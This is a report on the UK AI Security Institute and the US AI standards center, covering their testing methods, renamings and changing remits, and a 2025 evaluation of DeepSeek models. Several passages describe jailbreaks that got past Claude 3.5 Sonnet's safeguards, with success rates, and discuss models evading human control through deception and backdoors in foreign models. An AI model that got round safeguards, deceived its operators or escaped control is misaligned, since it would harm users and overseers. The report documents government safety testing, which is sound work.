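# The UK and US AI safety institutes since 2025: the turn to security and the testing of Chinese models

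## What the two institutes were set up to do

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangers to the public. The British one, the AI Security Institute, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one, CAISSI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Both started in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", or AISI. The British body replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Because the names have changed, this report calls them "the UK institute" and "the US center".

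The two institutes mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier-risk testing assesses whether such a model could contribute to severe harm, such as a cyberattack, a biological or chemical weapon, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Pre-deployment testing happens before the developer releases the model to the public, while there is still time to make changes.

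### Two foundings in one week

The British effort began first, in April 2023, when the government launched the Frontier AI Taskforce, originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce according to Infosecurity Magazine, with an initial £100 million. A month later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let the Taskforce test new models before release. Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", and officials then had to work out what this meant. They first asked for the model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, the government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

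Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*), and it launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Frontier AI Taskforce's research team became the core of the new body, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The institute's mission, set out in its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its staff were to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public.

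The early tests were to cover misuse by criminals or hostile states, loss of control, the strength of developers' protections, and "societal impacts", which included bias, manipulation, psychological harm and effects on democracy. The paper also drew a distinction between AI safety and AI security that matters for the later change of name. It defined safety as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and security, much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves against attack, disruption and theft. Ministers put both in scope from the start.

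Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US institute on 1 November, at the same summit. Its authority came from an executive order that President Biden had signed that week, and was fragile because the next president could revoke the order. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the lead in evaluating the most advanced models, along with work closer to NIST's traditional business: standards for safety, security and testing, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for outside researchers.

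### Access by consent

Neither body could make a company submit a model. The UK government wrote in the institute's founding paper that it was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its access to models depended on pledges made in 2023. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that staff wanted to preserve their relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

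The US center had no formal access to unreleased models until 29 August 2024, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each gave the center access to the company's "major new models" before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The center would work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not define a major model or set a minimum number of days of access. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating at any time.

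The Labour government elected in the UK in 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November, in *Our First Year*, the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, still expected a law that would put the institute on a statutory footing. Even so, access to models remained voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

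### How a government test works

Testers usually connect to a model running on the developer's own computers, so a company that can watch the test can learn the questions and train its next model to pass them. TIME described a compromise in which the companies kept no logs of the UK institute's tests and, in return, the testers typed no classified information into the models. They asked about harmless stand-ins instead. Irving reasoned that a model that can plan an advanced experiment with a harmless virus can do the same with a dangerous one.

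The testers also need more access than the public will get. To stop misuse, developers train their models to refuse some requests and put filters around them. These safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still know the answer. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore asks for a "helpful only" version without the trained refusals, alongside the version meant for release. It also asks that testers be able to switch filters off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk to the company's engineers. Developers decide how much of this access to grant.

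Using question sets is the testing method that takes the fewest resources. Testers put hundreds of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by subject experts. This covers a wide range of material in a few days, but the institute's staff warned against drawing strong conclusions from it alone, since people don't use models that way in real life.

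Agent tasks come closer to real use. The model gets a goal, a virtual computer and some software tools. It proposes a command, the test software runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" contests, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Testers often give the model ten attempts and count the task as solved if any one succeeds, a score known as Pass@10. This is generous, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting credit if attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). It is still a reasonable measure for hacking, since an attacker can also try ten times and knows when a break-in has worked.

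Human experts then probe the model by hand. A cyber specialist may give it hints or correct it midway to find out how much help it needs to finish a task it failed alone. Other experts attack the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Uplift studies, which compare how people do on a task with and without AI, take the longest.

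Because time before a release is short, the UK institute's staff designed their tests and drafted the report outline before they had access to the model. They sorted the work into three tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard test with some manual work took one to two weeks, and a full test with extensive attacks by experts could take several weeks. The testers report their findings to the developer, who decides how to respond. The results are best read as a lower bound on what the model can be made to do, since the public will have months to find tricks that a small team missed.

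### The baseline of late 2024

Before either institute changed its name, the two carried out joint exercises on two models. The first was the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the public report. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, with a report on 18 December. In both cases the two governments ran separate tests, compared results, and gave the developer their initial findings before release.

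It is unclear how long the testers had. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote only that they had "a limited period of access" to Sonnet, and they used the same words for o1. They did some expert probing but no uplift study, which looks like the UK institute's middle tier of one to two weeks, though that is a guess.

The table sets each model against the best of the older models that the testers ran for comparison.

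| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
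| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small, and the tests contain few tasks. The UK institute had 14 hacking tasks at apprentice level, meaning one to three years in the profession, so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% comes to about one task. The published figures for o1 also differ. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, NIST's web summary, gives it 36% on the apprentice tasks, while the full report gives 46%. Neither figure puts o1 ahead of the older models. It did pull ahead on the American challenges, where it solved three cryptography tasks that no other model had solved.

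The US center tested biology with a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research and compared the models' scores with those of PhD-level scientists. Sonnet fell well short of the scientists on planning gene-cloning work, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures. It slightly beat them at interpreting and manipulating DNA sequences when it had software tools for the task. To check whether the multiple-choice format had raised the models' scores, the testers rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce its own answers, and scores generally dropped. None of the questions dealt directly with weapons, and the center's staff said they were unsure how the scores related to real danger.

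The clearest finding in either report was that jailbreaks could get past Sonnet's safeguards. The US testers posed harmful requests and graded each reply from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of replies scored 1. Under each of four jailbreaks, most of them public, at least half scored 4 or 5. The UK testers reused an attack they had built for the previous Sonnet, without adapting it. On one set of harmful requests, it worked 78% of the time on the first try and 98% within five tries. They concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting what they wanted. The two institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. They did not test the further defenses a developer has outside the model. Still, Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model.

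The o1 exercise was more limited and did not test safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) disclosed that they had worked on an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. That version also had trouble using tools, so staff had to build workarounds, and they warned that a better-tuned o1 might score higher. But the US center had more expert help this time. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assisted with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with the biology tests. President Biden had also directed the center, in an October 2024 memorandum, to work with the NSA on classified evaluations, as TIME noted, so its ties to the security agencies predate its new name.

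### Five measures of testing

Testing can grow stronger in one respect and weaker in another, so it helps to keep five things apart.

1. Which developers the tests cover. At the end of 2024 the US center had agreements with two. The UK institute had worked with those two and Google DeepMind, and had evaluated 16 models in its first year, at least three of them before launch. Agreements matter less for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A government can test one of those without asking, wherever it comes from, though usually only after release.

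2. How early and how deep the access is. A week with a nearly finished model, its safeguards switched off on request, is worth more than a month with a version that differs from the one the public gets. Weights would allow a closer look still. In early 2025 the UK institute lacked the staff and equipment to examine them, but Irving said it would ask again if that changed.

3. Which risks the tests address. The joint reports kept to biology, cyber, AI development and safeguards. The UK institute had been looking further afield. One study in UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gave a model profiles of teenagers and asked it for career advice. It steered a pupil who liked French and History towards diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were less so.

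4. What the testers publish. The 2024 reports ran to dozens of pages, with methods and scores. Secrecy already had its place, though. The UK institute withheld its biology findings on both models, and its policy was to release only "a select portion" of results, for reasons of national security and commercial confidentiality. It had also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch, which became public only when TIME reported it in January 2025.

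5. What follows from a bad result. In 2024 nothing followed automatically. The UK institute was drafting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that should trigger some response, but no law stood behind them, and a developer could fix a problem, delay a release or carry on. Outsiders have the most trouble judging this measure, because the institute often did not disclose whether a company had acted on what the testers found.

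## The renamings and the new instructions

A minister can change which risks a testing body studies by writing a letter, but access to the models is harder to order because it depends on the companies. The official texts behind the new names are therefore good evidence of what each government wanted tested, but not of how well it was tested.

### London: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary at the time, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defense and foreign-policy officials. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risk. On 24 February Kyle explained the change twice more, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of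 Commons science and technology committee, and in a written statement to Parliament. The three texts overlap heavily but differ on some of the points that people later argued about.

The institute dropped bias from its work. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Other parts of his department would deal with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and by helping businesses adopt AI responsibly. In the written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) put it more gently, writing that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that the new name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on".

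That fairly describes where most of the effort went, but it leaves out the institute's work on bias. The founding paper listed bias among the "societal impacts" to test for, and in 2024 the institute's staff published the study in which a model gave rich and poor teenagers different career advice. It is hard to see who at the institute would run that study now. Dropping freedom of speech is odder, because it was not on the founding paper's list of early tests. The setting may explain it, though Kyle did not say so. At the same conference that day, US Vice President JD Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free speech.

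Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. One subject was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and earlier that month the government had announced a law against owning AI tools optimized for this. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organization, on the risks of frontier models. This partnership may not have been entirely new. The press release describes it in the future tense, but ten days later Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with Dstl, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of "deepening" its ties with the national security community.

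Loss of control stayed in the remit, though the Munich press release did not mention it. On 24 February, Kyle wrote about it to the committee and to Parliament in nearly the same words. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that danger could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that the country could not ignore such risks. This was a clear commitment, but Kyle did not assign a team or partner to it, as he did for criminal misuse.

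He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". US companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously", he wrote in the statement, but the government had to scrutinize every model, whatever its country of origin. He named no other country, but he was probably responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released an open-weight model rivaling leading American ones a few weeks before. The instruction gave the institute no new power, because its staff could already download and test any open-weight model, but it made such tests an expected part of the job. Kyle promised to share the research with allies and to keep both Houses of Parliament informed, but he did not promise to publish individual tests.

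The change also reversed the vocabulary of the founding paper, in which stopping someone from using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack counts as safety work. Kyle used "security" in its everyday sense of national security and protection from crime, so the institute could continue most of what it had called safety work and call it security.

Kyle gave several reasons for the change. He said that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected from such a body. He also argued that people would adopt AI widely, and bring the economic growth the government hoped for, only if they trusted the state to deal with the dangers. But he insisted in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". If that is right, his reasons explain little more than the new name.

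Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, took the change more seriously, describing it as a significant shift in the institute's mission away from ethical questions. Its reporter saw the first sign of this shift at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which had ended three days before Kyle spoke. There the UK and the US refused to sign a declaration in favor of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that 60 nations, including France, China and India, endorsed. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance".

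### Washington before the new name

Before the US center was renamed, it lost its legal footing when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had defined the models that most worried the government as those that could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also told the Commerce Department to make companies training the largest models report the results of their own safety tests. The department proposed a rule for this in September 2024 but never finished it. The revocation therefore ended the one plan for compulsory reporting, while the center's voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic could continue.

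Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made sustaining American dominance in AI US policy, called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days. It also told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order did not change the institute, which kept its old name for some months without public instructions about its purpose under the new policy.

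Outsiders had to infer the institute's direction from smaller signs. In February, Reuters, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that the US delegation to the Paris summit, led by Vice President Vance, would include no technical staff from the institute. Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The delegation's makeup is weak evidence about the institute's testing, because new administrations often rearrange delegations and the absence of technical staff from a trip tells us little about what the institute tests.

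The new agreement for the center's partners is stronger evidence, because it concerns the work itself. The center ran a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofit groups, whose members signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST. Will Knight reported in Wired in March 2025 that NIST had sent them an updated version. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", a phrase that closely follows Trump's January order. It had also removed a passage encouraging members to help find and fix models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, along with work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where it comes from.

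These terms governed what outside researchers contributed to the consortium, not the agreements under which the center's own staff tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The joint tests of 2024 had not covered any of the deleted subjects. But the consortium's direction did change permanently. In a 2026 notice, NIST gave it a focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups working on how to measure and evaluate AI.

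### Lutnick's six duties

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes the center the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and lists six duties for it.

The center would write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, and search the adversaries' systems for security holes and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors, which are hidden ways to take control of a system or change its behavior. It would also track the spread of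 foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would coordinate evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It would represent the US abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to secure American dominance of international standards.

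Lutnick's second duty for the center continues the pre-deployment testing of 2024, but with narrower wording. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's third category, models that evade human control, is missing, and "demonstrable" seems chosen to keep out dangers that nobody has yet observed. But "such as" leaves the list open, and a laboratory test in which a model deceives its operators would arguably count as a demonstration. The word "unclassified" leaves room for other agencies to lead the classified work.

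The duties concerning adversaries and competition were new. Biden's Commerce Department had founded the center to evaluate the most advanced models in general and gave it no special task concerning foreign ones. Lutnick did not tell the center to do less work on American models. But the June statement came with no extra money, and a small staff that has to test foreign systems, track their spread and report on the competition between countries has less time for everything else.

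"Censorship and regulations", Lutnick said in explaining the change, had long "been used under the guise of national security", and innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. This complaint doesn't fit the center well, because it had never regulated anyone, could not compel a company to hand over a model, and had published no rule that limited a release. He may have meant the reporting rule or the wider Biden program. He also did not move the center to a more political part of the government. A week later, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the center would stay inside the agency and work with its other AI programs.

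### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had asked for in January, on 23 July 2025. The plan made the center's job more specific in three ways.

The first concerns American models. The center was to lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House argued that because the US is ahead, the risks in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This argument had little to do with protecting the public from American companies. It gives the government a reason to test American models thoroughly and early, but less reason to publish what it finds or to press a developer to fix a problem.

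The White House plan told the center to research Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), linked this task to the growing popularity of Chinese models. The plan also had the center look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' systems used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy. The center published its first such evaluation, of several DeepSeek models, at the end of September. Kyle had removed political speech and bias from the UK institute's list five months before the plan, while the White House asked the US center to measure them, but only in Chinese models.

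The last group of tasks covers research and support. The center was to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on making AI systems easier to interpret and control and harder to attack. It was also to build national security tests with the security agencies and research institutions, bring federal agencies together at least twice a year to share lessons about evaluation, and help American developers protect their models from hackers and insiders. The DARPA project comes closer than anything else in these documents to restoring loss of control to the center's work, but it involves research on controlling AI rather than testing whether a company's next model can escape control.

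The plan listed these tasks as recommended policy actions, so they had the president's backing but no deadlines or penalties. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) listed the section on frontier-risk evaluations among the parts that he and his colleagues at a legal institute were most excited about, but he warned that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed. NIST later wrote in its news list that the president had "tasked" the center with collaborating with leading American developers, so the agency read the recommendations as instructions.

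Under the plan, NIST, the center's parent agency, was also to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. CSET's staff pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. None of this directly affected frontier-risk testing, but NIST now had political instructions about the content of its technical guidance.

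Eight months later the center described its own priorities, in terms closer to trade policy than to the evaluation section of the plan. NIST (2026) presented five focus areas to its advisers in March 2026:

- spreading AI through the US economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that others adopt American AI;
- tracking the competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

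Testing American models for severe risks would have to come under "secure deployment", and the list gives no indication that the center began as a place for testing dangerous models. But one slide is weak evidence of how staff spend their time, and agencies tend to describe themselves in terms their political leaders like.

### The remits side by side

The table compares the institutes' tasks in 2023 and 2024 with those in force since each was first renamed. The US column on the right combines the duties Lutnick set out with those in the Action Plan.

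| | UK institute, 2023–24 | UK institute since February 2025 | US center, 2023–24 | US center since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse | Crime and hostile states | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks, if the risk is "demonstrable" |
| Loss of control | Among the planned tests | Still in the remit, with no team named for it | In Biden's definition of risky models | Missing from the six duties; joint research with DARPA on controlling AI |
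| Bias and speech | Bias tests under "societal impacts" | Bias left to other parts of the department | Partners to help find discrimination | Partners to reduce "ideological bias"; checks of Chinese models for censorship |
| Foreign models | No special instruction | Test models "wherever they come from" | No special instruction | Compare with US models; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
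| Role abroad | Exchange findings with other governments | Share research with allies | Work with the UK institute and other safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules; US dominance of standards |

The row on access is the only one that did not change in either country, and pre-deployment testing depends on that access. Neither government gave its testers a right to see models or ended their existing arrangements. The two countries differ most in the rows on foreign models and the role abroad, where the US center acquired duties to American industry and the UK institute has no equivalent duties.

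### "Super intelligence"

The second American renaming began in September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the resulting order cites no other consultation. Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump was still defending the choice in December, when he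 called the new name "a much more accurate term", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order sets no such threshold. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that "SI" covers whatever federal law already defined as AI, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition includes spam filters. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants kept the old term. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress, which could change what the term covers.

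The center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, some time between that order and early November. October is the most likely month, but the evidence doesn't establish the exact day. By 30 September, a day after the order was signed, NIST had changed the title of its general web page on artificial intelligence to "Super intelligence". Wiley's lawyers noted on 2 October that the agency was still updating its communications. By 8 November the Associated Press was using CAISSI and said the center had had another name "until recently", in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On 24 November the center used the name in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance.

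The order alone would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The name chosen instead puts innovation before standards and adds "advancing". The duties barely changed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six duties of June 2025 in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. That could reflect a reorganization within NIST or just tidier wording, but either way it doesn't affect which models the center tests.

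A more important change in autumn 2026 does not appear on that page, so comparing the two lists of duties would not reveal it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. The center's name had no visible part in this change.

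Other critics objected to the word itself. Jason Blazakis argued in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that Trump had entered an unresolved dispute about where the technology leads. Some technologists expect superintelligence to bring enormous prosperity, and others expect that a superintelligent system with goals unlike ours could cause human extinction. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. Wiley's lawyers warned that federal terminology could drift away from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs, which would be a problem for a body that writes standards. Federal usage had not settled by December, when Giella found that some agencies still wrote "AI".

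### Objections to the new priorities

The sharpest criticism of the British change came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defense. Major AI companies had recently announced that they were bringing their models into national security work. She argued that these models have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the idea that the institute might investigate such risks, but feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give the systems a "clean chit" (approval) before they were ready. In her view, proper evaluation has to be insulated from industry partnerships.

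The official texts only partly support the first step of this argument. Kyle described the work with Dstl as assessing what advanced AI could do in science that might serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Such work examines what an enemy or a criminal might gain from a model. None of the three texts gives the institute the separate job of clearing models for use by British forces. Her point about independence is harder to answer. In the press release that renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services, and said it would seek more such agreements with leading AI companies. A different unit made the deal, but both units answered to Kyle, who was now seeking partnerships with the companies whose models the institute was supposed to test.

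In the US, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the renaming of AISI to CAISI as a change of priorities. He contrasted two visions of AI governance, one based on reducing long-term risk and on public accountability, the other on innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The center's sixth duty and its March 2026 list of focus areas fit his reading well. The Action Plan's section on evaluations fits it less well, since in it the White House asked for more testing of American frontier models than any law required. His point about accountability has held up better than his point about risk, because neither Lutnick nor the White House instructed the center to tell the public what it found in American models.

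Others welcomed the new center. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took its focus on security vulnerabilities and on both domestic and foreign models as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". In the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority for its mission.

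Defenders of both changes can also point to the record before 2025. Hogarth said in the press release on the new name that the UK institute's focus "from the start has been on security", and much of the evidence supports him. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 mostly covered hacking and biology, with the NSA helping on o1, and neither included a test for bias. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US center issued a second draft of its guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models. Neither government needed to rename its institute to test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, and either could keep almost all of the existing tests after doing so.

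The match is not exact, however. The 2024 reports had no chemistry tests, so on paper the US now gives that risk more priority. They did measure how well a model could improve other machine-learning models. An AI that speeds up AI research could make progress harder for people to oversee, yet neither Lutnick's duties nor Kyle's include this ability among their examples. The career-advice study has no obvious successor in the UK. In the US, the case that little changed is strongest for weapons and cyberattack testing. It is weakest for loss of control, which went from a category in a presidential order to a research project led by another agency.

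The center's latest guidance is in line with its older work. In November 2026, NIST invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, the kind of test that the two institutes left out when they tested Sonnet and o1.

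## The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, released in January 2025, unsettled the American technology industry because it performed well and had reportedly cost little to train. On 30 September the US center published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, its first report under the White House instruction to evaluate Chinese models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

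Officials had started similar work earlier. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported on 10 July that, according to a government memo, the State and Commerce Departments were putting a standard set of questions to Chinese models in English and Chinese and scoring how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. A State Department official said the results might become public to raise awareness. Two weeks later, the White House included such evaluations in its Action Plan. On 1 August, Senator Todd Young (2025) and other senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about a different concern, citing allegations by US officials that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

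### The models and the method

The center tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update named after its release date, 28 May) and V3.1, the newest and most capable of the three. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini (smaller and cheaper) and gpt-oss (open-weight), and Anthropic's Opus 4. All four American models were already public, so this was not pre-deployment testing.

The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* counts 13 as measures of performance, which presumably leaves six for security and political content. Some of the 19 were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

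Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the center's staff ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's online service. Ticong wrote as if this applied to all seven models, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so testers had to use those companies' services. The choice for DeepSeek is easy to defend, because American businesses often download the model or rent it from an American host, and a federal agency would hardly want to send its hacking tests to computers in China. But in some tests the center may have compared a bare model with a finished product, which matters most for the jailbreak results.

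Small errors in running another developer's model can lower its scores. CAISI says that when it tested a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026, it used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out such errors.

### Capability

NIST's main finding was that the best American model solved "over 20% more" software and cyber tasks than V3.1. The scores below are the percentage of tasks each model solved. CAISI republished them in December 2025, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to the comparison.

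| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
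| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

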